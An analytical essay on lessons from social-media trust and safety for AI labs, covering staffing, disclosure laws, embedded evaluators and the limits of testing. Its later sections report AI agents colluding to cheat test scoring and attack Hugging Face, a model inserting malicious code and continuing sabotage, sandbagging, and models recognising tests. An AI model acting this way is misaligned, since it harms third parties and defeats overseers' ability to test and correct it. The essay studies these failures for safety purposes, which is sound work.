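Legal duties have the best record of exposing a decline in safety work, but they have been less effective at preventing one. Australia's regulator, eSafety, got X's staffing figures because it could demand them, but it published them in January 2024, more than a year after the first layoffs. X also argued that it didn't have to answer an earlier notice about child abuse material because the regulator had sent it to Twitter, which no longer existed after a merger. According to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*, a court ruled that X had to respond. The ruling came in July 2025, over two years after the notice.

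Law also affects which jobs survive. *The State of Online Safety in Social Media* cites data showing that one in five new trust and safety jobs in 2025 was in policy and compliance, with many going to compliance professionals rather than people with long trust and safety experience. A company will protect the staff who write legally required reports before it protects investigators whose work isn't required by law.

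A law could instead set a minimum for the work itself. American nuclear plants must have a certain number of licensed operators on every shift. A similar rule might bar a lab from running its most capable models unless a minimum number of trained people are on call to stop them. A lab could adopt such a rule now, but without a law it could drop the rule at any time.

Written procedures may already have kept safety work going through one reorganisation. OpenAI's framework defined a critical level of hacking ability in advance, and the company acted on it in August even though it was dividing up the work of the team that had applied the framework. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. Procedures should also record the reasons for each step, so that a new manager who wants to save time can tell which steps are safe to remove.

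A lab should also have at least two people who can do each essential job. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 4%. But a layoff that closes their team removes both, so the second person should work in a different team. That person should run a real case or write a launch report every few months, since people forget what they don't practise. No study has tested this at a lab or a platform, but it takes little staff time, and hospitals and airlines do much the same.

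Shared tools can outlast the team that used them. The non-profit ROOST maintains free, open-source safety software, including Osprey, which helps staff investigate abuse and apply rules automatically, and Coop, which helps them review cases. Many of its staff come from platforms. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists a head of product who was Snapchat's first product manager for trust and safety, and a president who worked at Google and Graphika. If a company lays off the engineers who built its private tools, their replacements may have to start again, whereas with open tools they can get help from engineers at other companies. But someone still has to write the rules and read the cases, and ROOST is too new for anyone to know whether its tools keep safety work going after a layoff.

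Tying the safety budget to usage would let the team grow with the product. The number of cases waiting for review is probably a better basis than the number of users, because automation can reduce the work each user creates. Work on catastrophic risks needs a fixed minimum budget, since a new model can be dangerous before it has any users. No major lab has publicly adopted such a formula, so its value is uncertain.

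Public commitments have a poor record. OpenAI's promise to Superalignment didn't save the team, which lasted less than a year. The promise was also weaker than it sounded, since it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If a lab's computing power grows two and a half times a year, 20% of today's total will be only 1.3% of what it has in three years. A useful promise would give a share of the resources the lab has at the time and a date for reporting it. Even OpenAI's vague promise had some value, because Leike could point to it when he complained and outsiders could see that something had gone wrong.

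### How an outsider could notice a decline

An outsider should ask for staff numbers by function rather than rely on job titles or team names, which a company can change without changing the work. At X, the total would have shown a fairly ordinary cut and hidden the severe cut to engineers. Users per investigator, or cases per reviewer, would show if staffing had not kept up with growth.

Response times are easier to check without the company's help. A campaign group or journalist could send a lab the same 20 reports of harmful content every six months and record how long the lab takes to respond to each one. The reports should come from several accounts and countries, because a company short of staff may cut service in smaller markets first.

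Outsiders can also watch for delays in Anthropic's half-yearly figures or OpenAI's promised safety reports, figures that disappear, and new definitions that make comparison impossible. The number of safety announcements is less informative. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed three posts between 30 October and 9 November 2026, but OpenAI labelled one of them "Product".

Departures should also be measured against the size of the team. Kokotajlo's count was informative because it gave the size of the group before and after, whereas a list of famous people who have quit grows longer at any large company. It also helps to know whether the company filled the job, how long that took, and whether the new person has the same powers. Axios quotes a source who described the wave of departures from OpenAI in summer 2026 as a clearing of underperforming leaders. If that was true of the safety staff, OpenAI's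 own figures should soon show their successors doing the same work better.

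## Answering to outsiders and to political critics

Outsiders can measure how quickly a lab replies to reports of harmful content, but they can't see its test results or its staff's warnings unless someone discloses them. Platforms tried several kinds of disclosure, and each left out information that later became public in other ways.

### Reports that companies write about themselves

Google began publishing figures on government requests in 2010, and Facebook began reporting on its own enforcement in 2018. These voluntary reports showed how much content the companies removed and which governments had asked them to act. But the companies chose which measures to report, such as Facebook's flattering proactive rate.

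A lab's nearest equivalent is the system card, a document it publishes at a new model's launch to describe the model's tests, faults and safeguards. System cards are voluntary, and in April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without one, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

Three American states have since made some disclosure compulsory for the largest developers, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe:

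| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect certain whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

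These laws mainly concern catastrophic risks. A lab could probably comply with all three without revealing how many innocent users it bans or how it decides when to call the police.

### A board that can overrule the company

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, can reverse the company's decisions on individual posts. Meta has promised to obey those rulings but can decline the Board's advice on policy, as it did with some of the advice on cross-check. Carozza and Nossel, who sit on the Board, write that Meta created it because it "wanted out of the hotseat" after scandals over Myanmar and elections.

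The Oversight Board's best-known case was about Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. In 2021, the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook had made it indefinite, a penalty the company's rules didn't provide for.

The Board has been much less able to discover what Meta doesn't tell it. It learned the true scale of cross-check from Frances Haugen's leak, and complained that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, the Board objected that the company had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure. Still, Meta has kept its board, while Carozza and Nossel recall that Elon Musk announced a new moderation council when he bought Twitter, then dissolved the existing one two months later.

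No major lab has set up a similar body for its users. Carozza and Nossel want people to be able to object to a chatbot's false or harmful answers, get a reply, and reach a human in severe cases. They call the labs' content policies "paper-thin" because OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words long in December 2025, while Meta's social media rules were about 80 pages long. That comparison leaves out OpenAI's much longer Model Spec.

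An oversight board for chatbots would have less effect if it ruled on single answers, since the model will word the next one differently. It could do more by ruling on account bans or on whether a written principle is fair.

### Researchers and auditors

Outside researchers found things that platforms hadn't reported, but they depended on tools the companies could withdraw. Facebook's CrowdTangle showed which public posts were spreading, until Meta closed it in August 2024 and offered a replacement that fewer people could use. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Even companies that were willing to share data made mistakes. In 2021, Facebook admitted that data it had given academics left out about half of its American users.

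The Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a legal right to request data from the largest platforms. It also requires those platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor must rate compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform picks the auditor, but the auditor can't have done related consulting for it in the previous 12 months, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can find that a platform broke a duty but, as with the audit Meta commissioned, doesn't have to look for harms outside the audit's criteria.

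Researchers have one advantage with AI labs in that anyone can send a public model thousands of questions, but they can't see what a billion people ask it or what the model did before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for a living and wants more access, but its point about timing is sound.

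### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but sits in an AI lab's offices and uses the lab's internal systems. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. More than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such access should involve.

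Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, naming METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, another nonprofit, set out its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes some of Apollo's. They fall short of the letter in several places:

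| | What the letter asks for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same access as senior staff who do comparable work | Transluce gets a handful of models and selected tests, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Talking to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| Publication | Temporary redactions to protect critical interests, such as security and privacy | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
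| Reaching the board | Prompt, unfiltered contact | Transluce can escalate disputes to a board committee, which also gets the unredacted findings |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment |

Transluce itself says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the work is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it, but thinks the arrangement breaks Altman's promise.

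The ban on publishing results for internal-only models seems the most serious gap, because Apollo's argument is about those models. The right to describe the restrictions partly makes up for it. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the labs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's own standard, AEF-1. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the lab or a direct competitor, so someone who left the lab last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One member of a METR team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR apparently didn't hide this, since Bak-Coleman's evidence is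 METR's own disclosure page, but the answer on the checklist was still "No".

The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Labs and evaluators could easily adopt that rule and extend it to pending job offers. They should also ask about investors, since Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI.

### Leaks by staff

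Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages before leaving Facebook in 2021. The documents showed what the company's researchers had told its managers about cross-check, hate speech and the ranking of angry posts, details that were not in any official report. But a leaker chooses which documents to release, and readers may misunderstand them.

US law protects people who, like Haugen, report a company for misleading investors, but a lab employee may be worried about something that isn't illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

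California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting staff who report a catastrophic danger, even when the danger breaks no other law. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have no protection.

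### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential details with an outside safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third was Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

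OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no specific reasons and didn't link the firings to METR.

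The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave a longer account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak says managers told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He regarded that communication as his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

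Outsiders can't tell who is right. The main dispute is over whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the relevant policy as it stood at the time, without revealing anything about a model or an employee.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It didn't, but the access it granted in November was narrower than Altman had promised. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. The new system of approved contacts is restrictive, but at least it tells employees whom they can talk to. SB 53 would offer limited help in a similar case, because it protects disclosures to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.

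### Does regulation turn safety work into box-ticking?

Casey Newton argued in Platformer in July 2025 that the Digital Services Act had helped turn trust and safety from an idealistic effort to protect human rights into "a dull compliance regime". He wrote that companies concentrated on satisfying European lawyers and could relax in the United States, where the law demanded less. He also blamed political pressure and Musk's example. At the field's main conference that month, he found panels on age checks and staff well-being but no leader willing to criticise the industry's retreat in public.

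In Newton's column, however, staff also said that new laws had finally forced their companies to pay attention to child safety. A company's idealism also depends on its owner. Twitter left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023, a few months after Musk took over, but it still had to comply with the Digital Services Act. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

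Newton seems right about what compliance does to the job, but the older arrangement lasted only as long as executives wanted it. Better duties would probably be ones that are harder to satisfy with paperwork. A lab can meet a duty to publish a safety framework with a well-written document, but it would have more trouble faking a yearly figure for prevalence or response times if the law set the method and someone outside the lab drew the sample.

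### The charge of censorship

Many conservatives object to trust and safety work for a different reason. They argue that the teams suppressed lawful speech, mostly from the right, and that government officials encouraged them. Their evidence includes some serious mistakes:

- In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, citing its rule on hacked material. It reversed the decision within days. Facebook limited the story's reach, which Mark Zuckerberg later said it shouldn't have done.
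- In February 2021, Facebook banned claims that Covid was man-made. It lifted the ban in May, when the theory that the virus came from a laboratory was getting a more serious hearing.
- The Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk gave to journalists from December 2022, showed that staff had secretly limited the reach of some accounts. One belonged to Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed lockdowns. They also showed the FBI sending Twitter lists of accounts to review.
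- In a 2024 letter to Congress, Zuckerberg wrote that senior Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook over Covid posts, including jokes. He added that the decisions were the company's own.

Defenders reply that a request isn't an order, and that the Twitter Files also show staff turning officials down. Twitter's lawyers argued in 2023, after Musk bought the company, that the files didn't show government coercion. They had a reason to argue this, because they were defending Twitter against a lawsuit by Trump.

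Unequal penalties don't prove bias by themselves. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that Twitter accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the quality. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accounts on one side break a rule, and 50 of 1,000 on the other. A company that catches 90% of the rule-breakers on each side will ban 180 and 45, four times as many on one side, while treating both sides the same.

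That defence works only if the rule is fair. Facebook's ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made would have silenced people on a question that scientists hadn't settled, even if the company had applied it equally to everyone.

In 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana and then an appeals court found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 6–3 in Murthy v. Missouri in June 2024, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the government caused the harm they complained of or was likely to cause more. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The majority accepted that officials had played a role in some moderation decisions, but noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement.

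In two other cases that year, the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, and wrote that a platform's choices about what to show are protected expression. A lab is therefore probably within its constitutional rights to limit political content on its own initiative, but an official who uses threats to make it do so may be breaking the law.

### "Trust & Safety 2.0"

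David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, applied this critique to AI labs on the day the Forum published its letter. In a post on X, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) claimed that platforms had created trust and safety teams to censor conservatives during panics over Russia and Covid. He wrote that the plan now was to place "unfireable EA minders inside every AI company". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members fear an AI catastrophe.

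Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a similar case three days later. It points to people who have moved from work on disinformation to AI. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Trump's account without banning it, such as delaying his posts for seven days. Two years later, he joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants for experiments in public participation. The group also objects that investors in the labs fund the organisations that assess them, and that METR's chief executive has favoured open borders.

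Some of this evidence is weak. Facebook had moderators in 2008, long before either panic. Ovadya's committee advised on grants and didn't inspect any models. An evaluator's opinion on immigration has little to do with whether a model deceives its users.

The complaint about close ties is stronger, and Bak-Coleman reaches a similar conclusion without the political argument. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier labs. Others told Curi that the field is small and that former lab employees make good evaluators. Both points may be true, but a small field needs stricter disclosure than a large one.

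"Unfireable" is an exaggeration. The Forum asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. In practice, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, and the pilot lasts six weeks. The letter's supporters also don't all belong to one movement. They include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe. Several signatories do run evaluation organisations, which could gain work from the plan.

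So far, the evaluators are studying questions such as whether models deceive people or undermine their own safeguards, and they don't decide which opinions a chatbot may express. The critics could still prove right in the future, because Transluce's assessment also covers manipulation, and people disagree about when political persuasion becomes manipulative. A published remit that excludes lawful political opinion would make it much easier to notice if evaluators started judging it.

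Sacks would instead leave safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). That should worry conservatives too, because a private company blocked the laptop story without any outside check. The labs have signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so the administration doesn't seem to reject outside checks entirely.

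### What earned the distrust

Twitter had denied shadow banning, so evidence that it was quietly limiting accounts looked like proof that it had lied. A lab should publish its rules on political subjects and tell users when the model has left something out. It can keep a detection method secret if abusers would exploit it, but an outside evaluator should check that what the lab keeps secret is consistent with its published rules. The lab should also test for bias by asking the model for the same help from opposite political positions, then having people of different politics grade the answers. Anthropic released a test with paired prompts like these in November 2025.

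**Informal government requests.** Suppose a health official phones a lab's policy chief and asks that the chatbot stop discussing a vaccine's side effects. If the chatbot's answers change a week later, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence or the call caused the change. The lab should accept such requests only in writing, through one office, and ask the official which law applies. If someone's life is in danger, staff can act first and write the record afterwards. The lab's transparency report should count requests to change what the model says as well as requests for users' data.

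This would protect users whichever party is in power. In July 2025, Trump signed an order requiring language models the government uses to be neutral and unbiased, and his administration planned to refuse contracts to companies whose models were not. Companies can challenge an official order in court because it is public, but a private hint about what counts as biased would be much harder to challenge.

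Twitter first defended blocking the Hunter Biden laptop story under its hacked-material rule, then changed the rule. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely, a penalty its rules didn't include. People who already suspected political motives had little reason to believe the companies' next explanation. A lab should record its reason when it makes a decision, publish it if the case is public, and explain any later change. If a rule depends on a disputed fact, such as where a virus came from, it should have an expiry date so that someone has to check the evidence again before renewing it.

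## Where platform methods stop working

Most platform methods depend on a company being able to correct its mistakes. If a social network misses a fake job offer, somebody may lose a deposit, but staff can remove the offer, improve the classifier and take samples to check whether such offers are becoming rarer. An AI lab also has to prevent harms that would be unacceptable even once, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. And it has to prevent misconduct by the model itself, which has no close equivalent on a social network.

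The contrast isn't absolute, since nobody can undo the violence that people incited on social media in Myanmar. Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok and Rockstar Games before joining the French Center for AI Safety, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that labs should build on what platforms learned. She concedes that alignment and autonomous systems raise new technical problems, but says any widely used technology will cause some unintended harm, so a company should prepare to detect it and respond quickly: "Perfection is impossible, but preparedness is achievable." That standard is sensible for fake job offers, but even a quick response to an epidemic could come too late.

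### What clean tests can't rule out

A red team whose 1,000 attacks all fail still can't rule out a success rate of 0.3%, and the general rule behind that figure is easy to derive. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the tests leave open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

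p ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were higher than this, the tests would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a billion similar uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

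Even if a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests, a million similar requests from real users could produce 300. A lab could tolerate that many failures if they were spam, but not if they were usable plans for a biological weapon. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

Platforms could usually estimate how often the harms they sampled occurred, because those harms kept happening and staff could count them. A lab can't wait for enough disasters to estimate their rate, because it is supposed to prevent them. It also has to start counting again with each new model, since the old model's results may not apply.

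The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a small change in a test can alter the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. But when AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun, Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did 3% of the time. Opus 4.7 never did, though the 3/n limit applies to that result too.

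### What labs use instead

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab must add safeguards to a model or withhold it. The threshold applies to the whole model, before anyone has misused it. This avoids part of the statistical problem, because if a model can't design a weapon, it doesn't matter how often it fails to refuse requests for one.

OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra because of a threshold of this kind. *Path to Astra* describes Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Stamos says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar levels, and that Anthropic first applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

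Thresholds depend on knowing what a model can do, and testers may fail to bring out its full ability. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can also deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For example, a lab might argue that releasing a model won't help an untrained person start an epidemic because the model is bad at solving practical laboratory problems, filters stop most dangerous answers, and staff would notice someone who kept trying. Critics can then challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do with a single test score.

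*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for its training runs, but admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity.

Labs also use several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (isolated test environments) during research; alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model; and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

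Layering filters can make rare failures easier to test for. If a filter stops all 300 attacks in a test, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such attacks. If three filters each pass that test and fail for unrelated reasons, fewer than about one attack in a million should get past all of them. Establishing that rate by testing the whole system would take 3 million attacks. But if one attack in 1,000 gets past all three filters for the same reason, the real failure rate is at least 1,000 times the calculated rate. The lab should therefore look hard for attacks that get past several filters at once.

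Delaying a release gives other people time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief period to find and fix security weaknesses before AI hacking abilities become widely available. A lab can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is fairly close to the platform method of learning from mistakes, but it works only if the first mistake is small enough to survive.

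### When the model is the problem

Trust and safety teams are used to adversaries outside the company, but a misaligned model acts from inside, perhaps while doing a task the company gave it.

| | A user who abuses a product | A model that acts against its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What any customer gets | Possibly the lab's own code, files and computers |
| What the company can shut off | The user's account | The model or its tools, which honest users may also need |
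| How far one fault spreads | Usually one person or gang | Possibly to every copy of the model |
| Response to clearer rules | Honest users may comply | The model may know the rule and still break it |
| Behaviour in tests | Tests don't involve the real attacker | The model may recognise the test and behave better |

July's break-in at Hugging Face shows most of these differences. METR investigated the conduct of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that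 they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI hadn't told the agents to target Hugging Face, though it had reduced their safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking abilities. No malicious customer was involved, so banning an account wouldn't have helped. The agents coordinated a bit like the networks of fake accounts that Facebook investigated, but people ran those networks. Tracing the agents back to their operator would have led an investigator to OpenAI.

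Copies of a model may also be more alike than members of a gang. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, notes that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. The figure doesn't apply to all copies, because these agents had already found a place to cheat, and most of the agents OpenAI was testing at the time never found the board. Mowshowitz also reports Greenblatt's main conclusion that people don't yet have good ways to understand or oversee what such large groups of agents are doing and aiming for.

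The investigation shows that many agents can misbehave together without anyone asking them to. But it can't establish how often models behave this way, because it covered little beyond one week of activity and its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

Clearer rules may not be enough to prevent this. In a separate incident in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity test. No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. When reviewers misapply a rule, a platform can rewrite it or retrain them, but those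 fixes may not work on a model that can often recognise an action as harmful and still take it.

### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. In December 2026, AISI published findings from its tests of new models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

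A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour as a result. Anthropic used a different method, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored the results. The evidence connected Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

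Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports experiments in which removing models' awareness of a test increased their covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn's employer, Apollo Research (2026), argues that test awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding that awareness.

This raises the 3/n limit. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 400 tests show how it behaves otherwise. Its highest plausible failure rate when it isn't suspicious is then 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times the limit for 10,000 informative tests. That is the worst case, because suspicion may not change the model's behaviour, and the model may be just as suspicious in real use.

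More tests of the same kind won't fix the problem. A lab can make tests more realistic, or compare the model's behaviour when it is more and less aware of being tested. When a model suspects a test, the lab should also give good behaviour less weight than misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated.

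Monitoring models in use can catch some of what tests miss, but it faces similar difficulties. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a model's misconduct are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

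When AISI counted how often models cheated in its tests, it called the results lower bounds because its monitor might have missed some cases. A platform can survey its users to find out what it missed, but when an agent works alone, there may be no victim who knows anything happened.

### Models nobody can recall

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't ban these users, monitor their conversations or withdraw their copies.

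A company that keeps its weights private can combine training with filters, usage limits and account reviews. Stamos points out that once someone runs an open-weight model privately, its only safeguard is its safety training, which users can remove. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. A staged release doesn't work well either, since the first person to download the weights can copy them for everyone else.

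Much therefore depends on the decision to publish the model's weights. Before publishing, the developer should test a version without the safety training, because some users will use one. If that version is too dangerous, good refusal rates in the normal version do little to make publishing safer.

According to Stamos, Anthropic's position is that releasing a model's weights becomes irresponsible once the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But independent researchers can inspect open models, and their availability keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. In July 2024, the NTIA, a US government agency, recommended against restricting open-weight models at the level of capability they had then. That recommendation doesn't settle whether much stronger models should be restricted.

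Some platform methods still work after an open model has been released. Facebook can remove a gang's fake job offer without knowing which model wrote it, and a company that rents out computers to run open models can close a customer's account. OpenAI wants governments to place security duties on these hosting companies as well as on developers. These measures would reach people who rent computers or post their results publicly, but not someone who runs a model at home and keeps the results private.

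### How much of the platform approach survives

Vykhrest's case for platform experience includes assessing risks while a product is still an idea, setting limits that the company won't cross, and sharing lessons after something goes wrong. It doesn't depend on treating AI disasters like spam. Stamos likewise thinks trust and safety teams have decades of experience with problems the AI safety field is only now discovering. Incident response, thinking like an adversary, and independence from the people who want to launch a product could help with misalignment.

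AISI's response to its July incident supports this. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By 1 October, it could resume most of its work. A platform that had just discovered serious abuse of a feature would similarly limit the damage, then find and fix the weakness before reopening the feature.

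The incident is a reason not to expect too much from independence and adversarial thinking. AISI doesn't sell a model, so it had no launch to protect, and its staff study attacks for a living. Its agents still acted against real people. In its account of the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A lab can meet that requirement only by limiting, before the test starts, what the model can reach.
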